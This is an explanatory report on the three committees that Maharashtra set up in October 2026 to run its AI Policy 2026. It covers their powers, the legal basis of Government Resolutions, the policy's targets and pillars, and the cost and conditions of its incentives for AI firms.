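# Maharashtra's three committees for carrying out its AI Policy 2026

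## The October 2026 decision and the policy behind it

On 28 October 2026, the government of Maharashtra, the western Indian state whose capital is Mumbai, set up three committees to carry out its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026. The policy is the state's plan for promoting AI up to 2031. The government set up the committees through a Government Resolution (GR), a written order that puts a government decision into effect. The Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency, reported the order the same day, and a full version of its report appears in Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects, Approve Incentives* (2026).

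The Steering Committee gives strategic direction and oversees the whole policy. The Executive Committee approves the policy's incentives, such as subsidies, tax waivers and refunds of costs. It also coordinates AI projects that involve several departments. The Technical Committee checks proposals for eligibility and technical compliance, recommends suitable ones to the Executive Committee and monitors approved projects. The state also plans an online portal to help carry out the policy.

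Career civil servants lead the two upper committees. The chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, heads the Steering Committee. The secretary of the department of electronics, information technology and artificial intelligence (the AI department) heads the Executive Committee. Each department's secretary runs it under a minister and ranks below the chief secretary.

Most of the policy's figures are in Indian units, where one lakh is 100,000 and one crore is 10 million. The figures and the details of the October order come from agency reports and official statements. None of these reproduces the official text of the policy or the resolution, so anything that depends on exact wording, such as a definition or the limits of a committee's powers, remains uncertain.

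### What a Government Resolution can do

The executive branch issues a GR and needs no vote in the legislature to do so. A GR ranks below a statute, which the legislature passes. Indian courts also recognise statutory rules, which a government makes under a power given by a statute or the Constitution, and these rank above a GR too.

The constitutional basis for such orders is Article 162, which lets a state government take executive action on any matter on which the state's legislature can pass laws. In a dispute over an offer that a chief engineer had accepted, the Supreme Court of India held that Article 162 does not by itself give a state the power to make rules. The court classed the code that the engineer worked under as administrative instructions.

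Judges have applied similar reasoning to Maharashtra's GRs. The Supreme Court held in a case about recruitment to the state forest service that GRs cannot override statutory rules, SCC Online reported. In 2024, the Bombay High Court likewise held that GRs, as administrative instructions, could not displace the state's Pension Rules of 1982, according to the legal news site Verdictum. A GR can govern a matter where no statutory rules exist. One example, from a judgment in the case-law database Indian Kanoon, is postgraduate admissions to government medical colleges, which Maharashtra ran through GRs because it had no statutory rules for them.

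The government can therefore reshape or dissolve the AI Policy 2026's three committees by issuing another order. It has changed other GRs this way. In July 2020 it replaced a list of public works for the city of Akola with different ones, which a member of the state assembly challenged in the Bombay High Court in *Gowardhan v. State Of Maharashtra Through And Ors* (2022). The same rulings also limit what the committees can deliver. A GR alone would probably not be enough for an incentive that waives a statutory charge, and the state would have to use whatever power of exemption the statute contains.

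Companies do treat GRs as promises of money. In *Govind Milk And Milk Products Pvt. Ltd v. The State Of Maharashtra* (Pooniwalla, 2024), a dairy company asked the Bombay High Court to order the state to pay ₹1.25 crore (12.5 million rupees) in export subsidy for milk powder, relying on a GR of July 2018. An AI firm that didn't receive its subsidy might make a similar claim, and the wording of the AI Policy 2026 and of any approval letter would then matter a good deal.

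### From the first instruction to the committees

At a meeting on 31 December 2024, Maharashtra's information technology minister, Ashish Shelar, told officials to draft the state's first AI policy. Inc42's *Maharashtra Govt Planning To Draft AI Policy Soon* reports that his reasons included attracting business and creating jobs. The state assigned the drafting to a 16-member task force of officials and private-sector experts.

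The state cabinet approved the policy on 29 April 2026, sixteen months after Shelar's instruction. Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis, the head of the state government, chaired the meeting. News On AIR, the public broadcaster's news service, covered it that evening in *Maharashtra Government Announces Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026 to Boost Investment and Jobs* (2026).

PTI's October report gave a later date for the state's announcement of the policy, 6 May. This conflicts with the April coverage, which put the announcement and the cabinet's approval on the same day. The policy's own GR may be dated 6 May, since a department can issue the formal order some days after the cabinet decides, but PTI did not say so. CSIS's *States Weekly* (2026), a digest of Indian state policy from a Washington think tank, does not settle the matter. Its issue dated 6 May includes the Maharashtra policy, but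 the entry concerns the cabinet's approval and refers readers to a press release. The date of the policy's GR is therefore unconfirmed.

The three committees followed on 28 October, 26 weeks after the cabinet meeting. PTI mentioned no earlier body with the power to approve incentives under the policy, so it is unclear whether any firm could obtain them in the meantime.

### The targets for 2031

The state wants to attract more than ₹10,000 crore (100 billion rupees) of investment and create more than 1.5 lakh (150,000) jobs by 2031, according to Hindusthan Samachar's *Maharashtra announces its AI policy* (2026), an agency report from the day of the cabinet meeting. The investment target is a little over $1 billion at about 95 rupees to the US dollar, the rate implied by CSIS conversions in May. The state also plans to train two lakh (200,000) young people and professionals in AI skills, but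 the report gives no target year for the training.

The jobs figure of 1.5 lakh (150,000) has much better support than the higher figures on some pages. Officials gave it on the day of approval, according to Deccan Herald's *Maharashtra approves artificial intelligence policy, marks decisive leap in future of technology* (2026). Fadnavis repeated it a month later at a technology conference in Mumbai, in a speech covered by News On AIR's *Maharashtra govt to create AI Innovation Regions across the state* (2026). Kaur (2026), in *1.5 Million Jobs & Startup Boost by 2031*, wrongly put it at 15 lakh, ten times too high. DEAC's *Maharashtra Unveils Ambitious AI Policy* (2026), a spam page on an accreditation body's website, is also wrong. It has 125 lakh, or 12.5 million, which would be roughly one job for every ten people in the state.

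It is less clear how the state arrived at the number. Dividing the investment target by the jobs target gives about ₹6.7 lakh (670,000 rupees) per job. That would be very little for a data centre, which is expensive and employs few people, so the planners presumably expect most of the jobs to come from software, services and firms that adopt AI. Deccan Herald used the phrase "AI-based jobs", which could mean new posts at AI start-ups or existing kinds of jobs that now involve AI tools. Whether the state can declare the target met will depend largely on which definition it uses.

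Fadnavis expects AI to change about 70 per cent of jobs in the coming years, and he wants the government to revise the policy from time to time. Because the policy rests on executive orders, the government can revise it without asking the legislature, but a later government could also lower the targets that way.

### The seven pillars

The government arranged the policy under seven headings, which it calls pillars. Hindusthan Samachar went through them in order, and Mhamunkar (2026), in *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy 2026 Targeting ₹10,000 Cr Investment*, described most of them in clearer language. Together the two accounts give this list:

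1. The state will provide at least 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, let government departments use them as a shared service, and develop AI cities in five innovation zones.
2. It will create datasets in Marathi, the state's main language, and in regional and tribal languages, and set up a State AI Data Exchange with a link to AIKosh, the national government's data platform.
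3. It will open a Maharashtra Centre for Advanced AI Training, which industry and universities will run together.
4. It will pay part of the cost of adopting AI for 5,000 micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs), offer them a central platform under the name Maha AI Tools Hub, and start a ₹500 crore venture fund for AI start-ups.
5. It will set up 12 incubators across the state and give grants to start-ups, with extra support for those that women lead.
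6. It will establish Centres of Excellence in six fields: health, agriculture, education, urban development, Marathi language and culture, and finance and revenue.
7. It will create a permanent framework for the ethical use of AI and require every government department to undergo an AI readiness audit each year.

Parts of this list are reconstructed. Hindusthan Samachar numbered every pillar except the fourth, and the measures for MSMEs and the venture fund appear where the fourth should be. Its English text also describes the second pillar as "spatial data", which is probably a mistranslation. Mhamunkar wrote of a local data ecosystem, which fits the language datasets far better.

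The discrepancy over the venture fund is more serious. Hindusthan Samachar reported a ₹500 crore fund but said the government and industry would each contribute ₹2,500 crore, which would total ₹5,000 crore. Mhamunkar also reported a ₹500 crore fund, with equal contributions from the government and the private sector, or ₹250 crore each. The ₹2,500 crore figure therefore appears to have an extra zero.

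The five AI cities are the vaguest item. News On AIR reported that the cabinet approved "AI innovation cities", but a month later Fadnavis spoke of AI Innovation Regions. A city might mean a new business district with its own buildings and power supply, while a region might only be an area where firms qualify for certain benefits, which would cost far less. The coverage gives neither locations nor boundaries.

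The headline of Prahaar's *महाराष्ट्रात AI क्रांतीला वेग!* (2026), a Marathi newspaper report of 4 December, gives ₹24 crore for three centres of excellence, in Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur. The policy defines its six centres by field, whereas the headline identifies these three by city, so it is not clear whether they count towards the six.

Much of the work under the fourth and fifth pillars, and under a separate package of concessions to investors, is choosing among applicants and paying them. The Executive Committee's power over incentives and the Technical Committee's screening suit that work well. But the state also has to build the computing service, the data exchange and the training centre, and then keep them running for years. PTI did not say which committee, if any, would decide where the GPUs go or who operates them.

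### The proposed Maharashtra AI Mission

The policy proposes a Maharashtra AI Mission, which could be the body in charge. *Maharashtra announces AI Policy 2026 to boost industry, governance and public services* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, reported the proposal the day after the cabinet meeting. In Indian government usage, a mission is a programme with a defined goal, often with its own office and budget. The state took the idea from the IndiaAI Mission, the national government's programme for AI computing power, data, skills and start-ups. Mhamunkar described the Maharashtra version as a "nodal body", the Indian term for the agency that leads on a subject and deals with everyone else involved.

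PTI's report on the October resolution does not mention the Mission, and its relation to the three committees is unclear. The committees may be its governing structure under another name, in which case the state has already created most of what it proposed in April. Or the Mission may be an office, not yet created, that will do the daily work and report to the committees. That would be practical, because the senior officials on the Steering Committee have departments to run and cannot also manage a computing service or a training scheme for 200,000 people. The coverage so far gives no head, budget or starting date for the Mission.

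## How the three committees divide the work

Until the state creates the Mission, the three committees are the only bodies with known powers over the policy as a whole. PTI's report in Free Press Journal gives this division of work:

| | Steering Committee | Executive Committee | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Chief secretary | Secretary of the AI department | Not reported |
| Other members | Senior officials from finance, industries, planning, higher and technical education, revenue, energy, and skills and employment | Not reported | Not reported |
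| Powers | Gives strategic direction and oversees the policy | Approves incentives, coordinates projects that involve several departments, arranges partnerships with AI companies and research institutions | Checks proposals, recommends suitable ones, monitors approved projects |
| Schedule | Meets at least once every six months | Reviews progress every quarter | Not reported |

### The Steering Committee

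Whoever is chief secretary chairs the committee. Rajesh Agrawal held the post on 5 November, when he urged officials at a state training academy in Pune to use AI effectively, according to the Hindi news site Swarnim Pradesh.

Most of the seven departments control something that AI projects need. The revenue department handles land, the energy department electricity, and the industries department the state's wider efforts to attract investors. Two others cover universities and job training. The finance and planning departments redivided their work in August 2026. Mhamunkar reported in *Maharashtra Cabinet Approves Finance And Planning Department Restructuring* that budget matters and 28 posts would move from planning to finance, while planning would concentrate on monitoring policy and reviewing schemes. The finance official on the Steering Committee can therefore advise on what the state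 can afford, and the planning official on whether the policy is working.

PTI's list omits health, agriculture and urban development, although the policy provides for a Centre of Excellence in each of these fields. It also omits the AI department, whose secretary would presumably attend anyway. The list may be incomplete. If it is complete, several departments that would use the results of AI projects lack seats, unlike those that fund and supply the projects.

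The Steering Committee meets twice a year, which is often enough to set priorities and settle disputes between departments but not to decide individual cases. PTI reported no role for it in such cases, so a firm that applies for a subsidy would probably never deal with the committee.

### The Executive Committee

This committee holds most of the practical power because it decides who receives incentives. PTI did not report any upper limit on what the committee can approve, or whether larger sums need the cabinet's consent.

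It is also unclear whether the finance department has a seat on the Executive Committee. If it does, or if it must agree separately to each commitment, its officials can object before the state promises any money. If they sit only on the Steering Committee, they might not discuss a promise there until almost six months after the Executive Committee made it.

The committee's work on partnerships can conflict with its role in approving subsidies. A cloud company might help the state run its computing service and, in the same year, apply for a subsidy on a new data centre. The officials who wanted the company as a partner would then decide on its application. Many governments promote investment and approve subsidies through the same office, but they need rules for such conflicts of interest, and PTI mentioned none.

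The quarterly review covers progress on the policy. PTI did not say how often the committee will meet to decide proposals. It could meet every month or only at the reviews, in which case an applicant who just missed one would wait another three months.

### The Technical Committee

This committee tests for eligibility and technical compliance, terms that PTI did not define. Eligibility presumably means that the policy supports that type of applicant and project. Technical compliance presumably means that the project meets any technical requirements the state sets.

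The eligibility test could be hard to apply because almost any software firm can now say that it uses AI. The committee will have to distinguish companies that build or adapt AI systems from those that have added a bought-in chatbot to an old product, so it needs a member or adviser who knows the technology well enough to tell the difference.

PTI did not say who the members are or whether any come from outside the government. The state has named the members of a similar committee before, one on the use of AI and data analytics in colleges and universities that its higher and technical education department set up on 21 September 2026. Prokerala's *Maha govt forms AI, data analytics governance committee for higher education* (2026) lists them by name and post. Rajnish Kamat, the vice-chancellor of Shivaji University in Kolhapur, chairs the committee. Its members include joint and deputy secretaries,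 a system manager, a systems analyst and a statistical officer, all from the department or state education bodies.

An academic would chair a Technical Committee on that model, and officials would fill most of the other seats. Its members would know how the government works but might have little experience of the AI industry. The state could add private-sector experts, as it did for the task force that drafted the AI policy, but some of them might work for applicants or applicants' competitors.

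### One proposal from application to monitoring

Suppose that a small manufacturer in Nagpur wants the state to pay part of the cost of an AI system that finds defects in machine parts. From PTI's account, its proposal would go through five steps:

1. **Application.** The firm submits its proposal. PTI did not say which office receives it or what documents the firm needs.
2. **Scrutiny.** The Technical Committee checks that the firm is eligible and that the system complies with the technical requirements.
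3. **Recommendation.** If the proposal passes, the Technical Committee recommends it to the Executive Committee.
4. **Decision.** The Executive Committee approves the incentive or, presumably, refuses it.
5. **Monitoring.** The Technical Committee follows the project after approval.

The Technical Committee has more power than its name suggests. It sends only what PTI calls "suitable cases" to the Executive Committee, so a proposal that fails its tests may go no further. Its refusal could therefore be final for the manufacturer. PTI did not say whether the firm would receive reasons or could correct the proposal and resubmit it.

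PTI's description implies that the Executive Committee cannot approve a proposal unless the Technical Committee has recommended it. If it can, the Technical Committee's review is merely advisory. Only the wording of the resolution would settle this.

The value of the monitoring depends on when the state pays. If the manufacturer is paid in full on approval, the committee can do little about a system that never works, unless the state has a right to recover the money. If the state pays in instalments or reimburses the manufacturer after installation, it can withhold payment after a poor monitoring report.

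This route covers incentives, and other spending under the policy may follow a different one. On 4 December, five weeks after the state set up the committees, Prahaar reported ₹24 crore for three centres of excellence. The headline does not identify the body that approved the money, so it is not evidence that the committees have started work.

### The online portal

PTI wrote that there "will also be" an online portal to help carry out the policy. As of early December 2026, no report shows the portal in operation. PTI did not say whether firms would apply through it, and it could equally just publish guidelines and forms.

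The state launched other digital services on the day of the resolution. Swarnim Pradesh reported the opening of MahaIndus, which it described as a secure AI platform, and new versions of MahaDBT, which handles benefit payments, and Aaple Sarkar, which handles public services. The state also added services to MAITRI, its investor portal. None of these is the AI policy's own portal, but the state could accept applications for AI incentives through MAITRI instead of building a separate system.

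A portal that takes applications, rather than only providing guidelines and forms, could record when each proposal arrived and when it left each committee. Applicants could then see where their proposals were, and the Steering Committee could see which stage was slow.

### What the separation achieves

The Technical Committee tests proposals, and the Executive Committee, which has different members, approves the money. Someone who wanted a subsidy for an unsuitable project would have to get it past both. The arrangement also leaves a record, so if the Executive Committee approved a project that later failed, an auditor could compare its decision with the Technical Committee's recommendation and see which committee made the mistake.

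The Steering Committee is above them, and its chair outranks the secretary of the AI department. Deccan Chronicle ran the same PTI report under the headline *Maharashtra Govt Sets Up 3-Tier Panels to Oversee AI Policy, Approve Incentives* (2026), which describes the committees as three levels. PTI did not explicitly say that the Executive Committee reports to the Steering Committee, but that is the natural reading, since the Steering Committee oversees the whole policy.

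The value of this separation depends mainly on who sits on the Technical Committee. If its members are officials of the AI department, they work for the secretary who chairs the Executive Committee, and they would be checking proposals for a superior who might want a particular investment to go ahead. Members from other departments, universities or technical institutes would find it easier to reject a proposal.

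The Technical Committee's two jobs also conflict somewhat, because monitoring a project means checking the results of its own recommendation, and a bad report may suggest that it chose badly. The arrangement has a practical advantage, since the members already know what the firm promised and a new body would have to learn it. An occasional inspection by someone else, perhaps the planning department, would reduce the conflict at little cost.

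The AI department also has a stake in the outcome. It is responsible for the policy, and its secretary heads the committee that approves incentives under it. The director of the state's Directorate of Information Technology led the panel that drafted the policy, according to Mumbai Live's *16-member panel to draft state's first-ever AI policy*. The policy has targets for investment and jobs, and each approval helps the department report progress towards them. The department also knows the policy and the industry best, which is a good reason for its secretary to chair the committee. The main protection against overgenerous approvals would be a finance official with a vote on the Executive Committee, but PTI did not report one.

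The Steering Committee offers weaker protection. It can notice that total spending is too high or that few of the promised jobs have appeared, but by then the state may have made commitments that are hard to withdraw. It will also depend on information from the two committees below it unless it asks another department to check.

### The missing rules

PTI reported no time limits for any stage. If there are none, the Technical Committee could hold a proposal indefinitely without refusing it, and the firm would not know when it was entitled to complain.

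PTI did not mention an appeal process either. The chief secretary's committee is the obvious place for appeals, but it may meet only twice a year, so it would be slow to hear them. A firm could go to the Bombay High Court, as the dairy company did over its export subsidy, but few small firms would pay for a lawsuit over a modest grant.

It is also unclear whether the committees will publish their decisions. A list of recipients, amounts and promised results would let outsiders judge whether the incentives were producing jobs. Citizens can request such records under India's Right to Information Act of 2005, but officials can withhold some commercial information, and each request takes time.

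Conflict-of-interest rules would matter most if the Technical Committee included people from companies or universities. A professor might have to assess a start-up that a former student founded, or one in which the university holds shares. The usual remedy is for members to declare such interests and leave the room. PTI reported no such requirement for any of the three committees.

### When the first meetings are due

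PTI reported how often the committees are to meet but gave no dates. If the intervals are counted from 28 October 2026, the Executive Committee should complete its first quarterly review by 28 January 2027, and the Steering Committee should hold its first meeting by 28 April 2027. Neither date has passed, so the lack of news about meetings is not yet a sign of delay.

The AI department may instead follow the quarters of the Indian financial year, which runs from 1 April to 31 March. The first full quarter after the resolution would then end on 31 March 2027. The department could also hold a short first review in January, after the end of the quarter that was under way at the time of the resolution.

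The April date is one day short of a year after the cabinet approved the policy and four weeks into the next financial year. If the Steering Committee waits until then, it will first meet after the state has settled its 2027–28 budget, and any change of direction that needs more money may have to wait for a supplementary budget. A meeting in January or February would be far more useful.

By the end of October 2031, this schedule would produce 20 quarterly reviews and at least 10 meetings of the Steering Committee.

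### Scrutiny and delay

The policy offers help to 5,000 MSMEs. If each firm needed a separate approval, the Technical Committee would have to check about 1,000 proposals a year, or roughly 20 a week, until late 2031. If the Executive Committee decided them only at its quarterly reviews, it would face about 250 at a time. Proposals from start-ups and larger investors would add to this work, as would monitoring earlier projects. With so many cases, the officials would either fall behind or approve most of them on a quick reading.

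The state government has recently shown concern about delay. On 27 October, the day before it issued the AI resolution, the cabinet amended its policy on public-private partnerships, in which a private company builds or runs a public facility under contract. Prokerala's *Maha govt approves amendments to PPP Policy 2026 to accelerate infrastructure development* (2026) reported 11 amendments. Under one of them, a project seeking approval in principle no longer has to pass a committee called the Network Planning Group. The Maharashtra Institution for Transformation, a state advisory body, had asked for a clearer and simpler policy. Mhamunkar's *Maharashtra Cabinet Approves Amendments To PPP Policy 2026* listed the cabinet's aims as simpler approvals, fewer procedural complexities and better coordination among authorities.

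In July, the cabinet exempted the state road transport corporation's land projects from the partnership policy, then about four months old, to prevent delays. A committee under the transport minister took over the development of 213 sites, according to Prokerala's *Maha Cabinet exempts State Transport undertaking's land development projects from PPP policy* (2026). If AI approvals became slow, the cabinet might well respond similarly, by removing a step or exempting favoured projects.

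Removing a step would do more damage here than it did to the partnership policy, which still has several other checks. A department must first study whether a partnership project is feasible, in the public interest and good value for money. Companies then bid, and the state judges the bids on a single financial measure. An Empowered Committee approves projects that involve up to ₹25 crore (250 million rupees) of government assistance, land or premiums, and recommends larger ones to the Cabinet Infrastructure Committee. A grievance procedure covers issues above ₹5 crore.

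PTI reported no bidding for AI incentives. Companies competing for incentives have a reason to ask for less public money, but an applicant for a fixed incentive has a reason to claim everything the rules allow. The Technical Committee's check is therefore the main safeguard against weak or inflated claims. Without it, the AI department's own committee would approve proposals that no separate body had examined.

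The partnership policy offers a better way to save time, which is to treat small and large cases differently. The state could give small firms a standard grant after a simple document check and reserve full technical scrutiny for expensive or unusual projects. It could also set a time limit for each stage and require reasons for any refusal. The Executive Committee would then have more time for the large subsidies, where a mistake would cost the most.

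The partnership policy shares a weakness with the AI committees, because its Empowered Committee also checks the results of its own advice. It recommends large projects to the cabinet committee and later monitors how the developers carry them out. The state evidently finds this acceptable. For partnerships, however, ministers make the final decision on the largest projects, while PTI named no minister on any of the three AI committees.

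## The incentives and what they could cost

The state will use public money to attract the investment and jobs it wants by 2031, and the Executive Committee will decide which companies get it. Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Clears ₹10,000 Cr AI Policy* has the fullest list of incentives. The Hitavada's *Mah announces AI policy, envisages Rs 10,000 cr investment* (2026) and PSU Watch's *Maharashtra cabinet approves AI Policy 2026* relay the official statement on the cabinet's decision, so they are useful where news reports differ.

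| Incentive | Rate | Limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy | Up to 20% of fixed capital investment | No rupee limit reported | Companies that invest in AI |
| Stamp duty waiver | 100% | No rupee limit reported | Companies that invest in AI |
| Electricity subsidy | ₹2 per unit | Up to ten years | Companies that invest in AI |
| Patent refund | Not reported | ₹8 lakh for domestic patents, ₹10 lakh for international ones | Companies that invest in AI |
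| Certification refund | Not reported | ₹25 lakh | Companies that invest in AI |
| Exhibition rent refund | Not reported | ₹25 lakh | Companies at international exhibitions |
| Support for adopting AI | Up to 20% of the cost | 5,000 firms | MSMEs |
| Start-up grant | Not reported | ₹1 crore, or ₹1.25 crore if women lead the firm | Start-ups |

Fixed capital means the lasting assets a firm uses in its business, such as buildings and machinery. The minister Ashish Shelar said the state would subsidise machinery for AI-driven industries, so equipment evidently counts. It is less clear whether land or software licences do. A company that spends its money on rented computing power and salaries may have little fixed capital and so gain little from the subsidy.

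Stamp duty is a tax on legal documents, such as the deed for a sale or lease of land. If the rate were 5 per cent, a firm that bought land for ₹10 crore would save ₹50 lakh.

A unit of electricity is one kilowatt-hour, enough to run a 1,000-watt heater for an hour. The official statement says the subsidy lasts ten years, while Deccan Chronicle reports "up to 10 years", so some firms may qualify for a shorter period.

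The limits on patent refunds are also ambiguous. If they apply to each patent, a firm with ten domestic patents could claim ₹80 lakh, but if they apply to each firm, it could claim only ₹8 lakh. An earlier state scheme covered 80 per cent of a start-up's patent costs, up to ₹2 lakh for a domestic application and ₹10 lakh for an international one, according to Startup India's *States' Startup Ecosystem Ranking*, a national government assessment. The AI policy has quadrupled the domestic limit and kept the international limit the same.

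Hindusthan Samachar and Mhamunkar reported a flat 20 per cent subsidy for MSMEs. The official statement gives the figure as "up to 20 per cent", which is probably right and would let the committees pay less. Even with the full subsidy, a firm would pay 80 per cent of the cost itself. Maharashtra had about 63.85 lakh (6.385 million) registered MSMEs in December 2025, according to *Maharashtra State MSME Policy*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), so the 5,000 places are enough for only about one firm in 1,300.

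Reports differ most on the assistance for start-ups led by women. Deccan Chronicle reports additional assistance of up to ₹2.5 crore, plus 25 per cent. The official statement and Hindusthan Samachar both give ₹1.25 crore and an additional 25 per cent. An ordinary start-up can receive ₹1 crore, and adding 25 per cent to that gives ₹1.25 crore, not ₹2.5 crore, so the ₹1.25 crore and the 25 per cent almost certainly describe the same benefit.

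### The venture fund

The state will also put ₹250 crore into the ₹500 crore AI Startup Venture Fund, according to Shelar. His figure confirms that the ₹2,500 crore in Hindusthan Samachar's report has an extra zero.

A start-up can keep a grant without giving up any shares, provided it meets the conditions, whereas a venture fund buys part of the company. Suppose the fund paid ₹5 crore for a tenth of a start-up. If the company failed, the fund would lose its ₹5 crore. If the company were later worth ₹500 crore and the fund still held its full tenth, that share would be worth ₹50 crore. Most of a venture fund's profit usually comes from a few such successes, so the state could get back more than its ₹250 crore or lose much of it.

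The state hopes the policy will help produce at least one AI "unicorn", a private company worth $1 billion or more. At 95 rupees to the dollar, $1 billion is ₹9,500 crore, or 19 times the size of the fund. The fund could invest in such a company early, but later and much larger investments would have to come from other investors.

Maharashtra has some experience with such funds. Its 2018 start-up policy provided for a fund of funds, which invests in other venture funds that pick the companies. The fund was to start with ₹100 crore and reach ₹500 crore over five years. In March 2023 the state launched a separate ₹200 crore fund focused on advanced technology and women-led start-ups. Startup India counted more than 70 start-ups that received state funding between January 2023 and November 2024, when more than 25,800 had registered on the state's start-up portal.

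The April reports do not name a manager for the new fund. The choice matters because buying shares requires judging a company's prospects and price, which differs from checking whether an applicant meets published rules. The private half of the money offers some protection, since private investors would lose their own money on a bad choice. That protection would be weaker if the state agreed to take the first losses.

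### A worked example

A hypothetical firm invests ₹50 crore in a site in Maharashtra, all of it in eligible fixed capital, and its equipment draws a constant 1 megawatt (MW), or 1,000 kilowatts.

- **Capital subsidy:** 20 per cent of ₹50 crore is ₹10 crore, the most the firm could receive.
- **Electricity:** 1,000 kilowatts for the 8,760 hours in a year comes to 8.76 million units. At ₹2 each, the subsidy is worth about ₹1.75 crore a year.

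Over ten years the electricity subsidy would come to about ₹17.5 crore, well above the capital subsidy. Discounting later payments at 8 per cent a year would reduce its value at the start to about ₹11.8 crore, which is still more than the capital subsidy. The two incentives together would pay the firm ₹27.5 crore, or 55 per cent of its original investment, before any saving on stamp duty.

A software company would benefit much less. With 100 employees in a rented office and its computing in someone else's data centre, it would have little fixed capital, no land purchase and a small electricity bill. Yet the jobs target probably depends on such companies. None of the incentives in the official statement increases with the number of people a firm employs. The state's general industrial policy of December 2025 does include such an incentive, which refunds some firms half of their contributions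 to their workers' provident fund, a compulsory retirement savings scheme.

### What the state could pay

The April reports give no total budget for the policy, but the investment target gives a rough upper bound on the capital subsidy. If companies invest ₹10,000 crore and all of it qualifies for the full 20 per cent, the state will pay ₹2,000 crore. The real figure should be lower, because 20 per cent is the maximum rate and some of the investment will go on salaries, software and other things that are not fixed capital. The subsidy could exceed ₹2,000 crore only if investment went well past the target.

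₹2,000 crore would be about ₹1.33 lakh for each of the 1.5 lakh jobs. It would also be about 0.04 per cent of Maharashtra's output in 2024–25, which Startup India put at ₹45.32 lakh crore.

The electricity subsidy is harder to limit because it depends on how much power firms use, not how much they invest. Large data centres would add the most to the cost, if they qualify. A steady load of 100 MW, in one data centre or several, would cost the state about ₹175 crore a year and ₹1,752 crore over ten years, almost as much as the upper bound for the entire capital subsidy. The payments would also continue long after 2031, so later governments would have to fund them.

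Support for MSMEs should cost far less. If each of the 5,000 firms spent ₹10 lakh on AI and received the full 20 per cent, the total would be ₹100 crore. Start-up grants would cost up to ₹1 crore each, but the April reports do not give a target for the number of grants. The venture fund would add ₹250 crore of state money, and public projects such as the shared computing service and the training centre would add further costs.

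The only spending figure to emerge since October is the ₹24 crore for three centres of excellence that Prahaar reported on 4 December. That averages ₹8 crore each, which is modest compared with the possible subsidies to companies. Goa, a much smaller state, has put a figure of ₹250 crore on its whole policy, with help for up to 600 MSMEs, according to Business Standard's *Goa's AI leap* (2026). Maharashtra would spend as much on its share of the venture fund alone.

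### The missing caps and conditions

The incentives could cost much less if the policy's detailed rules include caps. Maharashtra's other incentive schemes have them, and the general industrial policy of December 2025 is the closest comparison. Its terms for MSMEs, as ICAI summarises them from published accounts, are stricter than those the state has announced for AI:

| | AI Policy 2026, as reported | General industrial policy, terms for MSMEs |
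|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy | Up to 20% of fixed capital, no rupee cap reported | Up to 20% of fixed capital, at most ₹25 crore, for favoured sectors |
| Stamp duty waiver | 100% | 50% in the more developed areas, 100% elsewhere |
| Electricity subsidy | ₹2 per unit for up to ten years, no rupee cap reported | ₹1 per unit for three years, at most ₹1 crore, in less developed areas only |
| Ceiling on all incentives together | None reported | For manufacturers, 30% to 100% of fixed capital, depending on the area |
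| Local employment | None reported | 80% of direct employees |

The ceiling on total incentives would make the biggest difference. Under the general policy, a small manufacturer that invested ₹50 crore in one of the most developed areas could receive at most ₹15 crore. The firm in the worked example could receive ₹27.5 crore from just two of the AI incentives. The April reports also do not indicate that the AI incentives are higher in poorer districts, as they are under the general policy. If they are not, most of the money would probably go to Mumbai and Pune, where much of the industry already is.

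The state must also decide whether a firm can claim under both policies, since an electronics factory that installs AI equipment might qualify for either. The state's 2019 industrial incentive scheme dealt with this by counting help from every department towards a single ceiling, according to a presentation from WIRC of ICAI, the accountants' western regional council. The scheme also lowered a firm's ceiling by five percentage points for each year's delay in starting production, so a ceiling of 40 per cent of investment would fall to 35 per cent if the firm started a year late.

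The AI policy may well contain similar rules that the cabinet's statement left out. A separate resolution, the Government of Maharashtra's *Package Scheme of Incentives* (2019), set out the 2019 scheme, and it lists earlier government orders going back to September 1964. After so many schemes, officials know that incentives need ceilings and deadlines. Until the state publishes the AI rules, though, a company cannot work out with any confidence what it would receive, and the finance department cannot estimate the cost with much confidence.

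### The case for paying companies

The government's main argument is jobs, and Shelar called large-scale employment the policy's primary objective. According to *Maharashtra IIS Policy 2025*, a summary by the accounting firm RSM India, the general industrial policy has similar aims on a larger scale. It seeks close to 50 lakh (5 million) direct jobs, more formal registration of small businesses, and growth in the state's poorer regions.

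Officials can also point to the size of the projects seeking incentives. TaxTMI, a tax news site, reported that a cabinet sub-committee under Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis had cleared projects with potential investment of ₹1.35 lakh crore (1.35 trillion rupees). The companies would receive capital subsidies and cheaper power, and the chief minister's office expected about one lakh (100,000) direct and indirect jobs. Both figures are forecasts from the day of approval.

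The AI policy's targets also look ambitious compared with the projects that the sub-committee cleared. Those projects would need ₹1.35 crore of investment for each job, about 20 times the ₹6.7 lakh that the targets imply. Much of the difference could come from the type of business, since a software office costs far less to equip than a semiconductor plant.

Some of the incentives are easier to justify than others. A small manufacturer may not know whether an AI system will work in its factory, and a subsidy reduces its loss if the system fails. Other firms can then learn from the result without paying for their own trial. A patent refund helps a young company protect an invention before it has much income. The case for incentives to large companies rests more on competition between states. An investor who has already decided to build in India may choose the state with the best offer, and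 Maharashtra then gains jobs and tax revenue that another state would have had. The state government answers to Maharashtra's voters, so it has a reason to make such offers even though India as a whole gains little from them.

### Late payments under earlier schemes

Companies have good reason to ask when they will be paid. The Hindu reported that the state still owed industry ₹1,300 crore under two earlier incentive schemes that had ended in March 2018. Thousands of businesses were waiting for payment, and a delegation met Fadnavis and threatened to protest. A senior official said the government had ordered a review to find the problems in the payment process.

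Money was a large part of the problem. Officials told The Hindu that the state's finances had weakened, partly because of changes in the dollar and the price of oil, and that the government had ignored its commitment. U.P.S. Madan, the most senior official in the finance department, acknowledged difficulties. It was an election year, and the government asked the Maharashtra Industrial Development Corporation (MIDC), a state body that develops and allots industrial land, to help with the payments. MIDC refused because it said it was already helping to finance several large projects. The Hindu also reported that the state then planned to raise ₹1,000 crore through bonds to pay subsidies it had promised years before.

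The government struggled to find ₹1,300 crore, even though that sum was also tiny beside the state's economy. The state can afford incentives only if each year's budget covers the claims that arrive that year. The AI incentives could cause the same trouble, especially if several large projects finish and claim their capital subsidies at the same time.

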